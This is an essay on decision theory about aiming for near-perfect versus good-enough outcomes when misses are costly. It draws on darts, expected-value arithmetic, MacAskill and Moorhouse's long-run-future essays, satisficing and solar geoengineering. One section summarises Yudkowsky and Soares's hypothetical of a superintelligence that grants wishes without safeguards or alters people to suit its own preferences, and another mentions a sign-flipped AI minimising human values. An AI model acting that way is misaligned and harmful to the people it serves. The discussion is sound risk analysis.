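# Whether to aim for near-perfect outcomes or accept imperfect ones when misses are costly

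## The choice between a narrow and a wide target

People who build or use something powerful often have to decide what result to aim for before they know how accurately they can produce it. Examples include a doctor setting a dose, an engineer deciding how light a structure can be, and a government considering whether to cool the climate artificially. They can aim for the best result, which usually leaves little room for error, aim for a lesser result that is easier to get, or hold back. Decision theory is the general study of how someone should make such choices, given what they believe and value.

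A target is the set of outcomes that count as success. It is narrow if it includes few of the likely outcomes and wide if it includes many. A miss is any outcome outside the chosen target.

Darts is a simple case. The highest-scoring region of the board is the triple 20, a thin strip worth 60 points. Most players aim there whatever their skill, but Tibshirani, Price and Taylor point out in *A Statistician Plays Darts* that this is not always the best strategy. In *Maximum Expected Reward Lines If Non Specialist (for darts)*, Füllgraf and Gemmer (2024) modelled throws as landing in a bell-shaped scatter around the aim point and calculated the average score for aiming at each point on the board. The best aim point depends on the player's spread, or how far their darts typically land from where they aim, measured as a standard deviation. With a spread below 1.6 cm, the triple 20 is best. Just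 above that, the best aim point jumps to the triple 19, and as the spread grows further it moves towards the bullseye. A player at the switching point lands about half of their darts within 1.8 cm of the aim point. Adjusting the aim gains up to 7.5 points per three darts compared with always aiming at the triple 20.

In darts, a miss only means scoring fewer points. Choosing between a narrow and a wide target is harder when a miss leaves people worse off than if they had never tried.

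### Three senses of "aiming for perfection"

"Aiming for perfection" can refer to three separate decisions, and an argument about one may not apply to the others.

Choosing a narrow target can mean trying for the best outcome. In an essay on decisions under uncertainty, Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a traveller deciding how early to aim to reach the station. Aiming earlier means more waiting and a smaller chance of missing the train, but it doesn't change how closely the traveller keeps to the time they aim for.

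Aiming for a narrow target can also mean putting a lot of money or time into accuracy, as a darts player does by practising. Cotton-Barratt gives the examples of a more expensive bike lock, which makes theft less likely, and a longer comparison of charities, which makes a good choice more likely.

Finally, it can mean demanding a high standard before going ahead. Doctors apply such standards daily. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing* contrasts malaria with suspected lung cancer. Malaria kills quickly, so a clinician may treat it even when it is not very probable. Chemotherapy is so toxic that the clinician wants to be nearly certain of the cancer diagnosis before starting.

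Someone with a modest aim can still be a perfectionist about accuracy and about when to go ahead. For example, a builder may test a plain footbridge for months and refuse to open it until it passes every test. A firm that rushes out an ambitious product aims high but is less strict about both.

### Expected value

The usual way to compare options with uncertain results is by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A ticket that pays £100 with probability 0.3, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of £30.

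Most outcomes have no price, so the numbers assigned to them must measure something other than money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the standard method with three holidays. Suppose someone likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok more and Cardiff most. They can have either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff is adjusted until the two options seem equally good to them. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok's value is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok is worth 0.75. The end points can be chosen for convenience, and Bangkok's value follows from them. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, for example, Bangkok would be worth 4.

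We can assign no attempt a value of 0 and the best outcome a value of 1. A good-enough outcome is one that is clearly acceptable but may be worth much less than the best. If it is worth 0.5, getting it for certain is as good as a coin toss between the best outcome and no attempt. The miss cost, L, is how far the value of a miss falls below that of no attempt, so a miss is worth −L. If L is 1, a coin toss between the best outcome and a miss is as good as no attempt.

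Some authors put the zero elsewhere, so their figures have to be converted before they are used here. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) rate humanity's long-run future on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. They define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and call a future near-best if it has at least 90% of that value. If a miss means extinction, and z is the value on their scale of the world in which nobody makes the attempt, then the miss cost L is z/(1 − z). This is 9 when z is 0.9 and about 0.11 when z is 0.1.

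The same disaster is therefore a much worse miss for people who were doing well without the attempt. Bostrom (2026) relies on this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when he compares developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. A patient who will die anyway loses little if the operation fails. Bostrom considers the interests of people who already exist. Someone who also counts future generations could value the world without the attempt much more, and so get a larger L from the same facts.

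### A worked example

Suppose a developer can aim for a narrow target, aim for a wide target, or make no attempt. Hitting the narrow target is worth 1 and has a probability of 0.6, while hitting the wide target is worth 0.5 and has a probability of 0.9. Missing either target is worth −L, and making no attempt is worth 0.

The expected value of the narrow target is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × L = 0.6 − 0.4L. The expected value of the wide target is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × L = 0.45 − 0.1L.

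| Miss cost L | Narrow target | Wide target | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.45 | Narrow |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.425 | Narrow |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Narrow and wide tie |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.35 | Wide |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.30 | Wide |
| 3 | −0.60 | 0.15 | Wide |
| 4.5 | −1.20 | 0 | Wide and no attempt tie |
| 6 | −1.80 | −0.15 | No attempt |

The developer's skill is the same in every row. The narrow target is the best choice when L is below 0.5, and the wide target is best when L is between 0.5 and 4.5. Above 4.5, the developer does best to aim for neither.

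The result also depends on the value of the wide target. If the hit probabilities stay the same and that value rises from 0.5 to two thirds or more, the narrow target is never the best option, even when a miss causes no loss. If the value falls below one sixth, the wide target is never the best option, and the developer should try for the narrow target while L is below 1.5 and make no attempt above that. Two people who agree about every risk can therefore disagree about the target because one of them thinks the lesser outcome is worth very little.

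### The general rule

Let p be the chance of hitting the narrow target, q the chance of hitting the wide one, and g the value of the wide one. The narrow target has the expected value p − (1 − p)L, which is the same as p(1 + L) − L. The wide target has the expected value qg − (1 − q)L, or q(g + L) − L. The final −L is common to both and cancels. The narrow target is therefore better when

p/q > (g + L)/(1 + L).

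The left side is the narrow target's chance of success divided by the wide target's. The right side is the gain from hitting the wide target instead of missing, divided by the gain from hitting the narrow target instead of missing. In the worked example, p/q is two thirds, and the right side reaches two thirds when L is 0.5.

When a miss does no harm, L is 0 and the right side equals g, so a wide target worth half as much as the narrow one must be more than twice as easy to hit to be the better choice. As L grows, the right side approaches 1. With g at 0.5, it is 0.75 when L is 1, 0.95 when L is 9 and 0.995 when L is 99. When L is 99, the narrow target is worth choosing only if its chance of success is at least 99.5% of the wide target's. The difference in value between the two successes is then tiny compared with the gap between either one and a miss, so the choice depends almost entirely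 on the chance of hitting.

A case from Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) shows that L may have to be quite large before one can ignore everything except the chance of success. The essay criticises Maxipok, Bostrom's principle that altruists should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential). Suppose that a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to 0%, but would also make the future 5% less valuable by locking in more authoritarian control and less diversity. Under Maxipok, altruists should accept the government. But if extinction is worth 0 and the freer future is worth 1, going without the government has an expected value of 0.99, while accepting it guarantees only 0.95, so going without is better. Accepting it would be better only if extinction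 were worth less than −4 on this scale.

The rule compares the two targets only with each other. A formula from medicine can be applied to the same quantities to find the go-ahead standard, the chance of success above which an attempt is better than no attempt. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates Pauker and Kassirer's result that a doctor who can do no more tests should treat when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H). B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. Replacing B with 1 and H with L gives a standard of L/(1 + L) for the narrow target. For the wide target, g replaces 1, which gives L/(g + L). When L is 99 and g is 0.5, even the wide target needs a chance of success of about 99.5%.

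Extra accuracy is worth more when misses do more harm, whichever target one picks. For the narrow target, raising p by ten percentage points adds 0.1 × (1 + L) to the expected value, which is 0.1 when L is 0 and 1.0 when L is 9.

### What the example takes for granted

The arithmetic is simple because the example has only two targets and relies on four assumptions, each of which can fail. Many real choices offer a continuous range of aim points.

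This comparison gives both targets the same miss cost, but someone who misses the narrow target may still land in the wide one, as a dart that misses the triple 20 may still score a single 20. If half of the misses on the narrow target were good-enough outcomes worth 0.5, its expected value would be 0.7 − 0.2L, and it would remain the better choice until L reached 2.5. Misses on the narrow target can also cost more than misses on the wide one. Brian Tomasik argues on his website Reducing Suffering that a near miss can be worse than an outcome that falls far short of the target. His extreme case is an AI system that represents human values perfectly but, because of a reversed sign, works to minimise them. If misses on the narrow target cost twice as much as misses on the wide one, the narrow target stops being the better choice once the wide target's miss cost passes about 0.21.

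The calculation also assumes that the probabilities are known in advance, which they seldom are. If the developer's true chance of hitting the narrow target is 0.5 and not 0.6, the switching point falls from 0.5 to 0.125. Overestimating by ten percentage points is not unusual for something nobody has done before. Füllgraf and Gemmer had to assume that the scatter of darts follows a bell curve and is the same wherever the player aims, even though their players can throw as many practice darts as they like.

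The developer has only one attempt. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching a near-best future to sailing to an uninhabited island, which is easier if the crew can send out small boats first. Three independent tries at a target, each with a 0.6 chance of success, give a 0.936 chance of at least one hit, but only if the developer can try again after a miss.

The example ranks options by expected value, as the prevailing theory of rational choice does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four challenges to that theory: unbounded value, goods that are hard to compare, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

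### Five positions

There are five broad positions on which target to choose. Some people would aim for the best outcome because they think the lesser outcomes within easy reach give up most of the available value. Others think a good-enough outcome keeps much of the value and is far easier to hit, so they would settle for it. A more pessimistic group puts avoiding the worst outcomes first, and is wary of any plan whose near misses could be terrible, however good its successes. Many engineers would calculate a safety margin, the distance deliberately kept between the aim point and the edge beyond which results are disastrous, and would choose how ambitious to be based on how widely results scatter and how bad a miss would be. A final group would wait, test and correct before taking any irreversible step, since the chance of hitting either target may be much better later.

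## The case for aiming at the best outcome

In the worked example, nobody should choose the wide target if it is worth less than one sixth as much as the best outcome. The case for aiming at the best outcome is that many outcomes that look good enough are worth about that little, or less. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue this about humanity's long-run future in *No Easy Eutopia* ("eutopia" is their word for a near-best future).

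MacAskill (2025) uses round numbers close to his own views to illustrate how much could be at stake in *Better Futures*, the series that contains the essay. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, and a future without catastrophe would be worth 10% of the best feasible one. Removing all risk of catastrophe would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02. Leaving the risk unchanged but making the surviving futures as good as feasible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, which is 36 times as much. This comparison depends heavily on the 10% figure. It also leaves out difficulty, and MacAskill thinks improving the surviving futures is probably the harder task.

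### A utopia that may be worth little

Besides near-best futures, Moorhouse and MacAskill define mostly-great ones, which have at least 50% of the value of the best feasible future. They measure value with gambles, as in the holiday example, but here the gambles are between the best feasible future and extinction. Any future that is less than mostly-great is therefore worse than a 60% chance of a near-best future with a 40% chance of extinction, because that gamble is worth at least 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%, of the best feasible future. They add in footnotes that this is only a claim about which prospect to hope for. Someone could agree and still think it wrong to take such a gamble with other people's lives.

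They apply this test to what they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings hardly suffer. The summary *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* compares getting this world for certain with a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction. They admit that their own intuition strongly favours the certain utopia, which amounts to valuing it at more than 0.1. They think this intuition is wrong, because such a society could have serious flaws that its inhabitants never notice.

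A society could be flawed because it is too small. Humanity's descendants could in principle reach about 20 billion galaxies. If value grows in proportion to the number of flourishing lives, a society that stays near one star achieves almost none of the value it could. Nobody there would feel the loss, because a larger society would not make them better off.

The inhabitants could also be wrong about what makes a life go well. Philosophers disagree about whether wellbeing consists only of good experiences or also includes things like knowledge and friendship. The disagreement makes little practical difference today, because money, health and education help on either view. It would matter much more to a society that could design new kinds of minds. Such a society might fill the world with beings who feel constant bliss but never learn or achieve anything, or with rich and varied lives that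 contain far less happiness than the same resources could produce. The beings might be content either way.

A third flaw concerns digital beings. If people own them as they own software, the ownership may be wrong even if the digital beings enjoy their work. If they get full voting rights, they may soon outnumber humans and take over most decisions, which would be a disaster on the view that human values have special importance. Playing safe is difficult when both policies are terrible according to some reasonable moral view.

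History gives this argument some support. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that most people since the rise of farming have lived in societies with practices like slavery and the subjugation of women, and that the wrong was often not obvious even to the victims. This is good evidence that whole societies overlook serious wrongs, but weaker evidence that one overlooked wrong would remove most of the value of an otherwise happy world. That second claim depends on disputed moral views. For example, someone who thinks it no better to have more people will not count a small population as a loss.

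A future that achieves only a small share of the best feasible value can still contain a great deal of value. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a Q&A on the Effective Altruism Forum, Moorhouse warns against thinking of such futures as barren. A common-sense utopia might score close to zero on this scale and still contain far more joy and freedom than humanity has ever had.

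### Value as a product

Moorhouse and MacAskill use a simple model to show how one flaw could do so much damage. In the model, the value of the future is found by multiplying together its scores on several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Each score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and doesn't depend on the others.

With N factors, the mean value is (1/2)^N, because each factor averages one half. Five factors give a mean of 1/32, or about 0.03. The table compares this with a model in which the value is the average of the five scores.

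| | Product of five factors | Average of five factors |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| Median | 0.009 | 0.50 |
| 75th percentile | 0.034 | 0.59 |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| 99.99th percentile | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Share of futures that are mostly-great | 0.6% | 62% |

Moorhouse and MacAskill report the mean, 75th percentile and 99.9th percentile of the product of the five factors, and treat the 99.9th percentile as the best feasible future. Their own definition of the best feasible future uses the 99.99th percentile, which is 0.64. By that standard, a future that scores 0.7 on all five factors is worth 0.17, or about a quarter of the best feasible value. A future that scores 0.8 on every factor is only just mostly-great.

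When factors multiply, the weakest one matters most. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with six scores: 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.021. Adding 0.1 to the 0.87 raises the product to about 0.024, while adding 0.1 to the 0.03 raises it to 0.092. If the 0.03 stayed the same, even perfect scores on the other five would raise the product only to 0.03.

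A small improvement in one factor changes the product by the size of the improvement times the product of all the other factors. That multiplier is largest for the factor with the lowest score. Here, a small improvement in the weakest factor is worth 29 times as much as an equal improvement in the factor that scores 0.87, so it is the better investment unless it takes more than 29 times the resources. But people can't choose to improve the weakest factor if it is a flaw they haven't noticed.

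The model's conclusions depend on the assumption that value works like a product, which the model itself can't establish. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that personal wealth is distributed roughly as it would be if many factors multiplied together. They also suggest that someone whose life is going well except for severe depression may have a level of wellbeing closer to that of an average life than the best lives. These examples make the assumption plausible, although the second suggests that good health and good friends still count for something when one factor is very low.

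The results also depend on the factors being independent. A society wise enough to get one thing right may well get others right too. In the extreme case, where all five factors always have the same score, about 13% of futures are mostly-great instead of 0.6%. The number of factors is also a modelling choice, and each extra factor halves the mean. The blog post *Thoughts on William MacAskill’s Better Futures* extends the model to hundreds of factors and finds that the average future is then worth almost nothing compared with a near-best one.

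Moorhouse and MacAskill have a separate argument that doesn't rely on the product model. They go through the main ways of valuing futures, with and without an upper limit on how good things can get, and find that most of them also make the target narrow.

### Why a narrow target can still be likely

A narrow target can still be easy to hit for someone who aims well, as the triple 20 is for a good darts player. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill measure how narrow a target a mostly-great future is by asking how often society would reach one if people tried no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes. They say little in that paper about what would happen if people tried harder.

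Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the next essay in the series, takes up that question with an analogy to flight. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but aircraft are common because engineers looked for the shapes that work. Flight also evolved more than once because natural selection favoured it, even though very few possible genomes produce working wings. Reaching a near-best future likewise depends on whether something pushes events towards it. Without such a push, reaching one would be an extraordinary coincidence.

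Self-interest could move society some of the way towards the best outcome, since it has made the world much richer even though few people were aiming at global wealth. But it gives people little reason to create good lives that don't benefit them, or to treat digital servants well. The essay therefore focuses on two routes in which at least some people aim at what is best.

The first route is for most people to come to share the correct moral view and want to act on it. The paper argues that this is unlikely. People today agree about the value of health and wealth largely because these are useful for almost any purpose, and the agreement may end once everyone has plenty of both. Small differences in values could then lead people to want very different things. The paper also argues that convergence is doubtful whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, they may be so strange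 that people who learn them don't want to act on them. If there are none, there is little reason to expect people who start with different values to end up with exactly the same ones.

Trade between groups is the second route, and the authors find it more promising. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, while a minority wants the greatest possible total wellbeing. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach. Each group would get nearly everything it wants, because the majority's wishes need relatively few resources. A deal would be much harder if both groups wanted almost every galaxy for different purposes, unless they could find a use of resources that satisfied both. Trade can't help if power belongs to a few people who all lack the correct view, or if a majority bans the things a minority values most.

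People who can bargain can also make threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless a group that does care hands over its resources. If the group gives in, it has less to spend on good ends, and if it refuses, the animals suffer. Forethought argues that if bad things count much more heavily than good ones, threats carried out with even a small share of the world's resources could cancel most of the future's value or make the future worse than extinction. It also says it has not studied threats in depth and that little public research exists, so it's hard to know how much weight to give this danger.

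MacAskill once thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was below 1% of what it could be. The arguments about convergence and trade raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and closer analysis lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%. These figures are personal judgements about expected value, not probabilities of reaching the target, but they suggest that someone can think the target is extremely narrow and still see a real chance of reaching it.

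### An AI that cares about people

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a related argument about artificial superintelligence in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence would have to care about people in the right way for people to flourish, that this is a narrow target, and that barely missing it would probably be catastrophic.

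Suppose an AI has millions of preferences, and one of them is for free people to get what they want. Things could still go badly for humanity, even if people received a millionth of the universe's resources, which would seem like a generous share. The AI might grant every wish without safeguards until somebody wishes for humanity's destruction. It might enforce the values of the 2020s forever, or alter people to suit its other preferences. These examples are meant as illustrations, not predictions.

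Moorhouse and MacAskill think that a society that misses the best future may still get a wonderful one. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even a small, pleasant reserve for humans is a narrow target, so a developer gains little safety by trying to settle for less. They conclude that developers shouldn't rush to build superintelligence. Believing that the target is narrow therefore doesn't always support aiming at it now.

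As the flight analogy suggests, a long list of ways to miss shows that the target is narrow, but showing that a hit is unlikely also requires evidence that developers steer badly. Yudkowsky and Soares think they do, because current training methods are far too crude. This is an empirical claim about engineering, and examples of badly granted wishes can't settle it.

It may also be possible to specify a narrow target without describing all of it. In a footnote, If Anyone Builds It accepts that developers need not list every human value with the right weight. They could in principle build an AI that tries to do what people mean, or what people would want if they were wiser and knew more. An AI that let people correct its mistakes would make the first attempt even less critical. Yudkowsky and Soares think both kinds of AI would be very hard to build with present methods. Their concession weakens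 the argument based on the number of human values, but not their doubts about engineering.

### Outcomes below zero

Every outcome in the product model is worth more than extinction, which has a value of 0. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* calls this a major mistake, because humanity could easily produce a future with negative value, for example by spreading wild animals that suffer across the universe. In the discussion thread, Moorhouse replies that he and MacAskill left such futures out to keep the argument focused, and that they don't consider them negligible or very unlikely.

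That explains the omission, but the omission still affects the choice of target. If people are already heading for a future worth only 0.05, they would lose little on this scale by going extinct. The miss cost L is then 0.05/0.95, or about 0.05, and trying for the best outcome is better than not trying whenever the chance of success is above 5%.

The attempt needs a much higher chance of success if a miss means a future as bad as the best one is good. Such a future is worth −1, which makes L about 1.1 and the required chance roughly 53%. MacAskill estimates in draft work that bad things like suffering should count about four to ten times as much as good things. A miss would then be worth −4 to −10, and the required chance would rise to between 81% and 91%. He expects people to create bad things less often than they pass up good ones, which would make these misses rarer, but the product model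 can't be used to estimate how rare they are.

Negative scores also change which improvements are worthwhile. Suppose four factors score 0.5 and the fifth, the treatment of digital beings, scores −0.2. The product is about −0.01. Raising the other four scores to 0.9 lowers it to about −0.13, because this makes a bad future larger and more capable. Fixing the negative factor has to come first. The blog post similarly warns that increasing humanity's power could do harm.

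If value does behave like a product, the model is therefore a good reason to be precise once an attempt is under way. It doesn't establish whether to make the attempt when misses could be worse than extinction.

### Steering without a destination

A commenter in the discussion thread questions whether society should choose a destination at all. Moorhouse and MacAskill picture a voyage to an island. The commenter instead pictures society as a ship already moving through better and worse waters, and would rather improve the ship so that it reliably finds better ones. If society will probably miss the best outcome anyway, a reliable way to reach good outcomes may be worth more than a long search for the best one.

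Moorhouse agrees that the island image wrongly suggests one region of success surrounded by failure, and that life on board matters too. He also grants that the plan with the highest chance of a great future could be a bad one, such as giving all power to a few people and hoping they use it well. He defends a looser rule of thumb of favouring actions that make great futures more likely, and hopes that mostly the same actions will improve ordinary futures. Preventing a concentration of power, for instance, seems good for both.

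MacAskill thinks people today have almost no idea what the best feasible futures would look like, and that choosing one now would be a great mistake. His immediate goal is viatopia, his term for a state from which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. It would probably have very low existential risk, room for many moral views, and careful decision-making that keeps many futures open. This fits the product model well, since people who don't know which factor is weakest need a way to find out.

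The two approaches can still conflict. The commenter mentions a problem from Gerald Gaus's *The Tyranny of the Ideal*, which is that the nearest improvement may lead away from the best outcome. For example, a government might offer peace and prosperity in exchange for permanent control over what people may believe. Someone who only wants steady improvement could accept, while someone who wants to keep the best futures possible would have to refuse and give up an immediate gain.

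## The case for settling for a good-enough outcome

Aiming for a good-enough outcome can have a higher expected value than aiming for the best one, even when the best is worth far more, because the good-enough outcome is easier to achieve. This is why the developer in the worked example should settle when misses are moderately costly. Other arguments for settling apply when people can't calculate expected value because they have too many options to examine or don't know the probabilities. Bostrom's argument is based on the idea that some disasters are so large that avoiding them outweighs almost everything else.

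### Stopping at the first acceptable option

Satisficing means choosing an option that meets a set standard, without looking for the best one. The idea goes back to economist Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Standard theory assumes that people can rank every possible outcome and know the outcome of each option, or at least the probabilities of its possible outcomes. Simon saw no evidence that anyone does this in complex situations. He estimated that 16 moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, could be played in about 10^24 ways. Looking for a clearly winning position instead of the best move could reduce the lines of play to examine to fewer than 100.

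Simon's other main example is a house sale. The seller sets an aspiration level of $15,000 and considers any price above it satisfactory. One objection is that any sensible seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, even though both are satisfactory. Simon answers that offers often arrive one at a time, so a seller who refuses $16,000 may never see $25,000. The seller raises the aspiration level if good offers come easily, lowers it if they don't, and takes the first satisfactory offer.

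In an appendix, Simon shows that the best aspiration level for a seller who knows the probability of every offer is the average price the seller would get by refusing today's offer and choosing optimally afterwards. Suppose one offer arrives on each of three days, each is equally likely to be anywhere from $10,000 to $20,000, and the seller has to accept the last one. The third offer is worth $15,000 on average, so on the second day the seller should accept anything above $15,000. The average price from the last two days is then $16,250, so that is the right minimum for the first day. A seller who follows both rules gets $16,953 on average.

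A seller who uses a rough standard, asking for $15,000 on both of the first two days, gets $16,875, which is only $78 less. An overambitious seller who holds out for $19,000 gets $15,855, over $1,000 less.

Simon took the idea further in a 1956 paper about a simple organism searching for what it needs. He recalls in his autobiography, *Models of my life*, that he used the image of a maze to show how such an organism could survive by meeting several needs well enough.

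Satisficing of this kind saves effort, and it makes most sense when the effort of searching is large compared with the benefit of finding a better option. People who are about to use a powerful technology for the first time are usually in the opposite position. They may lose a lot by comparing designs for another year, but much less than they would by making a bad choice that nobody can reverse.

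### Good enough as a standard in its own right

The philosopher Michael Slote defended a stronger view in 1984. According to *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022), Slote thinks a person may sell a house for a large sum because it is good enough, even if they would prefer more and could get it with no additional effort. Saving effort therefore can't justify the choice. Philip Pettit replied that someone who knows which of two options is better has no reason to take the worse one.

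*Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (Bradley, 2006) objects to satisficing consequentialism, the view that an action is right if its consequences are good enough. Bradley sets out several versions of the view and argues that each one permits people to bring about a worse outcome to prevent a better one. For example, if saving ten people out of twelve is good enough, the view would allow someone to stop a rescuer from saving all twelve, as long as ten still survive.

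Defenders of the view usually want to avoid a morality that demands endless sacrifice. A person who gives half their income to charity has surely done enough, even though giving more would do more good. Bradley replies that versions of the view that account for personal sacrifice also fail. John Turri's *You Can't Get Away With Murder That Easily* defends satisficing against a similar attack by treating his test as necessary but not sufficient for an outcome to be good enough. This blocks the counterexamples but leaves open what else an outcome needs. Other defenders limit how much effort morality can demand and require people to do the best they can within that limit, but this gives up the idea of a fixed level of outcome that is good enough.

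A developer who chooses a wide target because the narrow one is hard to hit has a reason to accept the lesser outcome, so this objection doesn't apply. It applies once the developer learns that the narrow target is just as easy to hit and no more dangerous to miss. Slote's critics think the developer would then have no reason to keep aiming for the lesser outcome.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

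Simon once informally tested students and friends with a problem in which one option led to either a very large profit or ruin, and they had no way to calculate the odds. They disliked that option and tried to invent others that depended less on the uncertain event. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, propose a similar approach called robust satisficing, in which people decide what would count as good enough, then choose the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances.

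With a miss cost of 0.25 and the original hit probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, the narrow target is the better choice for the developer in the worked example. But the developer may know only that the chance of hitting the narrow target is between 0.3 and 0.9, and that the chance of hitting the wide one is between 0.85 and 0.95. The table gives the share of each range that meets various standards.

| Lowest acceptable expected value | Narrow target | Wide target | Choice |
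|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | Tie |
| 0.3 | 77% | 100% | Wide |
| 0.4 | 63% | 83% | Wide |
| 0.45 | 57% | 17% | Narrow |

The rule favours the wide target at moderate standards, even though the developer's best guess is that the narrow one is better. A slightly stricter standard reverses the choice. The rule therefore works well only if the standard is well chosen, and people have to choose it themselves.

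Analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method of this kind for problems under deep uncertainty, where the evidence is too poor to support definite probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad describe how two of them, Robalino and Lempert, studied whether governments should add subsidies for energy-efficient technology to a carbon tax. They compared the tax alone, subsidies alone and the two combined across 1,611 scenarios, each based on a plausible set of assumptions. They scored each policy by its regret, or how far it fell short of the best policy in the same scenario. The combination was preferable when the probabilities of severe damage from climate change and of an economy that departs from textbook assumptions about learning and returns to scale were both moderate or high.

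The method can also lead people to better options. In a flood-defence example from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science's *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, analysts test policies against many possible futures. They use the results to think of new policies, such as a different layout of walls, and then test again. Simon's friends did something similar when they refused to choose from the options he gave them.

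If we choose the option that is *best* in the largest number of scenarios, our choice can depend on how analysts describe the options. Mogensen and Thorstad illustrate this by treating each set of probabilities as a voter. Suppose 40% of the voters favour a carbon tax alone and 60% favour a combination with subsidies. If the analysts list a generous and a modest version of the combination, the 60% may split into two groups of 30%, and the tax wins. If every voter can instead approve all the options that are good enough, both versions of the combination keep their support.

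The case for settling works only if the standard for "good enough" is fixed. Regret can't be that standard, because adding a new option can change how much regret the others have. A fixed standard is also better for assessing disasters. If a runaway greenhouse effect became unavoidable, every policy would have zero regret, but the result would still be a catastrophe. Mogensen and Thorstad add that some other voting method, one that doesn't use the idea of "good enough", might be better than both.

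They also raise a deeper problem, which is that saying an option is acceptable over 77% of a range requires a way of measuring the range. The table above gives every value in the range equal weight. If those weights are probabilities, the developer has a definite probability after all. Averaging the values from 0.3 to 0.9 gives 0.6, and at 0.6 the narrow target has the higher expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a possible reply, that the evidence may support only a range, with no single correct probability within it. In that case, the weights can't be the chances that each value is the correct one. The reply is less convincing when analysts count possible futures, since exactly one of those will happen.

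No one has a track record that settles the matter either, because these policies take decades or centuries to play out. Robust satisficing is easier to defend as a check on an estimate than as a replacement for one. In the example, a developer who needs an expected value of at least 0.3 can see that the narrow target remains acceptable until its chance of success falls from 0.6 to 0.44. The developer can at least investigate whether the estimate could be that wrong.

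### Cancelling half of global warming

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for instance with a layer of fine particles in the stratosphere. Cancelling all the warming caused by greenhouse gases this way would leave the world with less rain on average than it had before the warming, because dimming sunlight has a stronger effect on rainfall, relative to its effect on temperature, than greenhouse gases do. Some researchers have studied a smaller dose that would cancel half the warming.

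*Halving warming with idealized solar geoengineering moderates key climate hazards* (Irvine, Emanuel and colleagues, 2019) simulates a doubling of carbon dioxide, with the sun dimmed enough to halve the resulting warming. It uses a climate model detailed enough to simulate tropical cyclones, along with 12 other models. In the detailed model, dimming made the change in water availability larger instead of smaller on less than 0.4% of ice-free land, and the same was true for extreme rainfall. Dimming also offset most of the increase in tropical cyclone intensity.

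Turning down the sun in a model leaves out some effects of real particles, which would also warm the stratosphere and affect the ozone layer. *Halving warming with stratospheric aerosol geoengineering moderates policy-relevant climate hazards* (Irvine and Keith, 2020) repeated the test using simulations of stratospheric particles. This time the change in water availability became larger on 1.3% of land, and those places got wetter. The paper estimated the effects of the half dose by scaling down the results of a larger one, so its finding depends on the effects being roughly proportional to the dose.

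A simple calculation shows why cancelling half the warming might be enough. Suppose the harm from warming grows with the square of the warming and totals 1 if none is cancelled. Halving the warming then removes three quarters of the harm. Suppose the side effects also grow with the square of the dose and reach c at the full dose, which cancels all the warming. The net gain is 1 − c from cancelling all the warming and 0.75 − 0.25c from cancelling half, so half is better whenever c is above one third. The best dose is 1/(1 + c) of the full dose, which equals half only if the side effects of a full dose would be as bad as the warming itself. At c = 1/3, the best choice is to cancel three quarters of the warming.

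The climate models can't be used to estimate how large c is, because much of it may be political. Counting the land where changes get larger also gives little information about who lives there or how well they can cope. Biermann and colleagues (2022) argue in *Solar Geoengineering* that the present international system couldn't govern the technology fairly at a planetary scale, and they call for an agreement not to use it. A half dose doesn't resolve that objection, since countries would still have to agree on what "half" means and keep to it for decades. It does reduce the danger of the programme suddenly stopping, because only half as much hidden warming would quickly return.

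### Maxipok

Bostrom's Maxipok principle, which he offers as a rule of thumb, sets one of the widest targets proposed for humanity, since any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe counts as "OK". It is attractive because the long-term future could be so large that even a small reduction in the chance of losing it seems to outweigh any other improvement.

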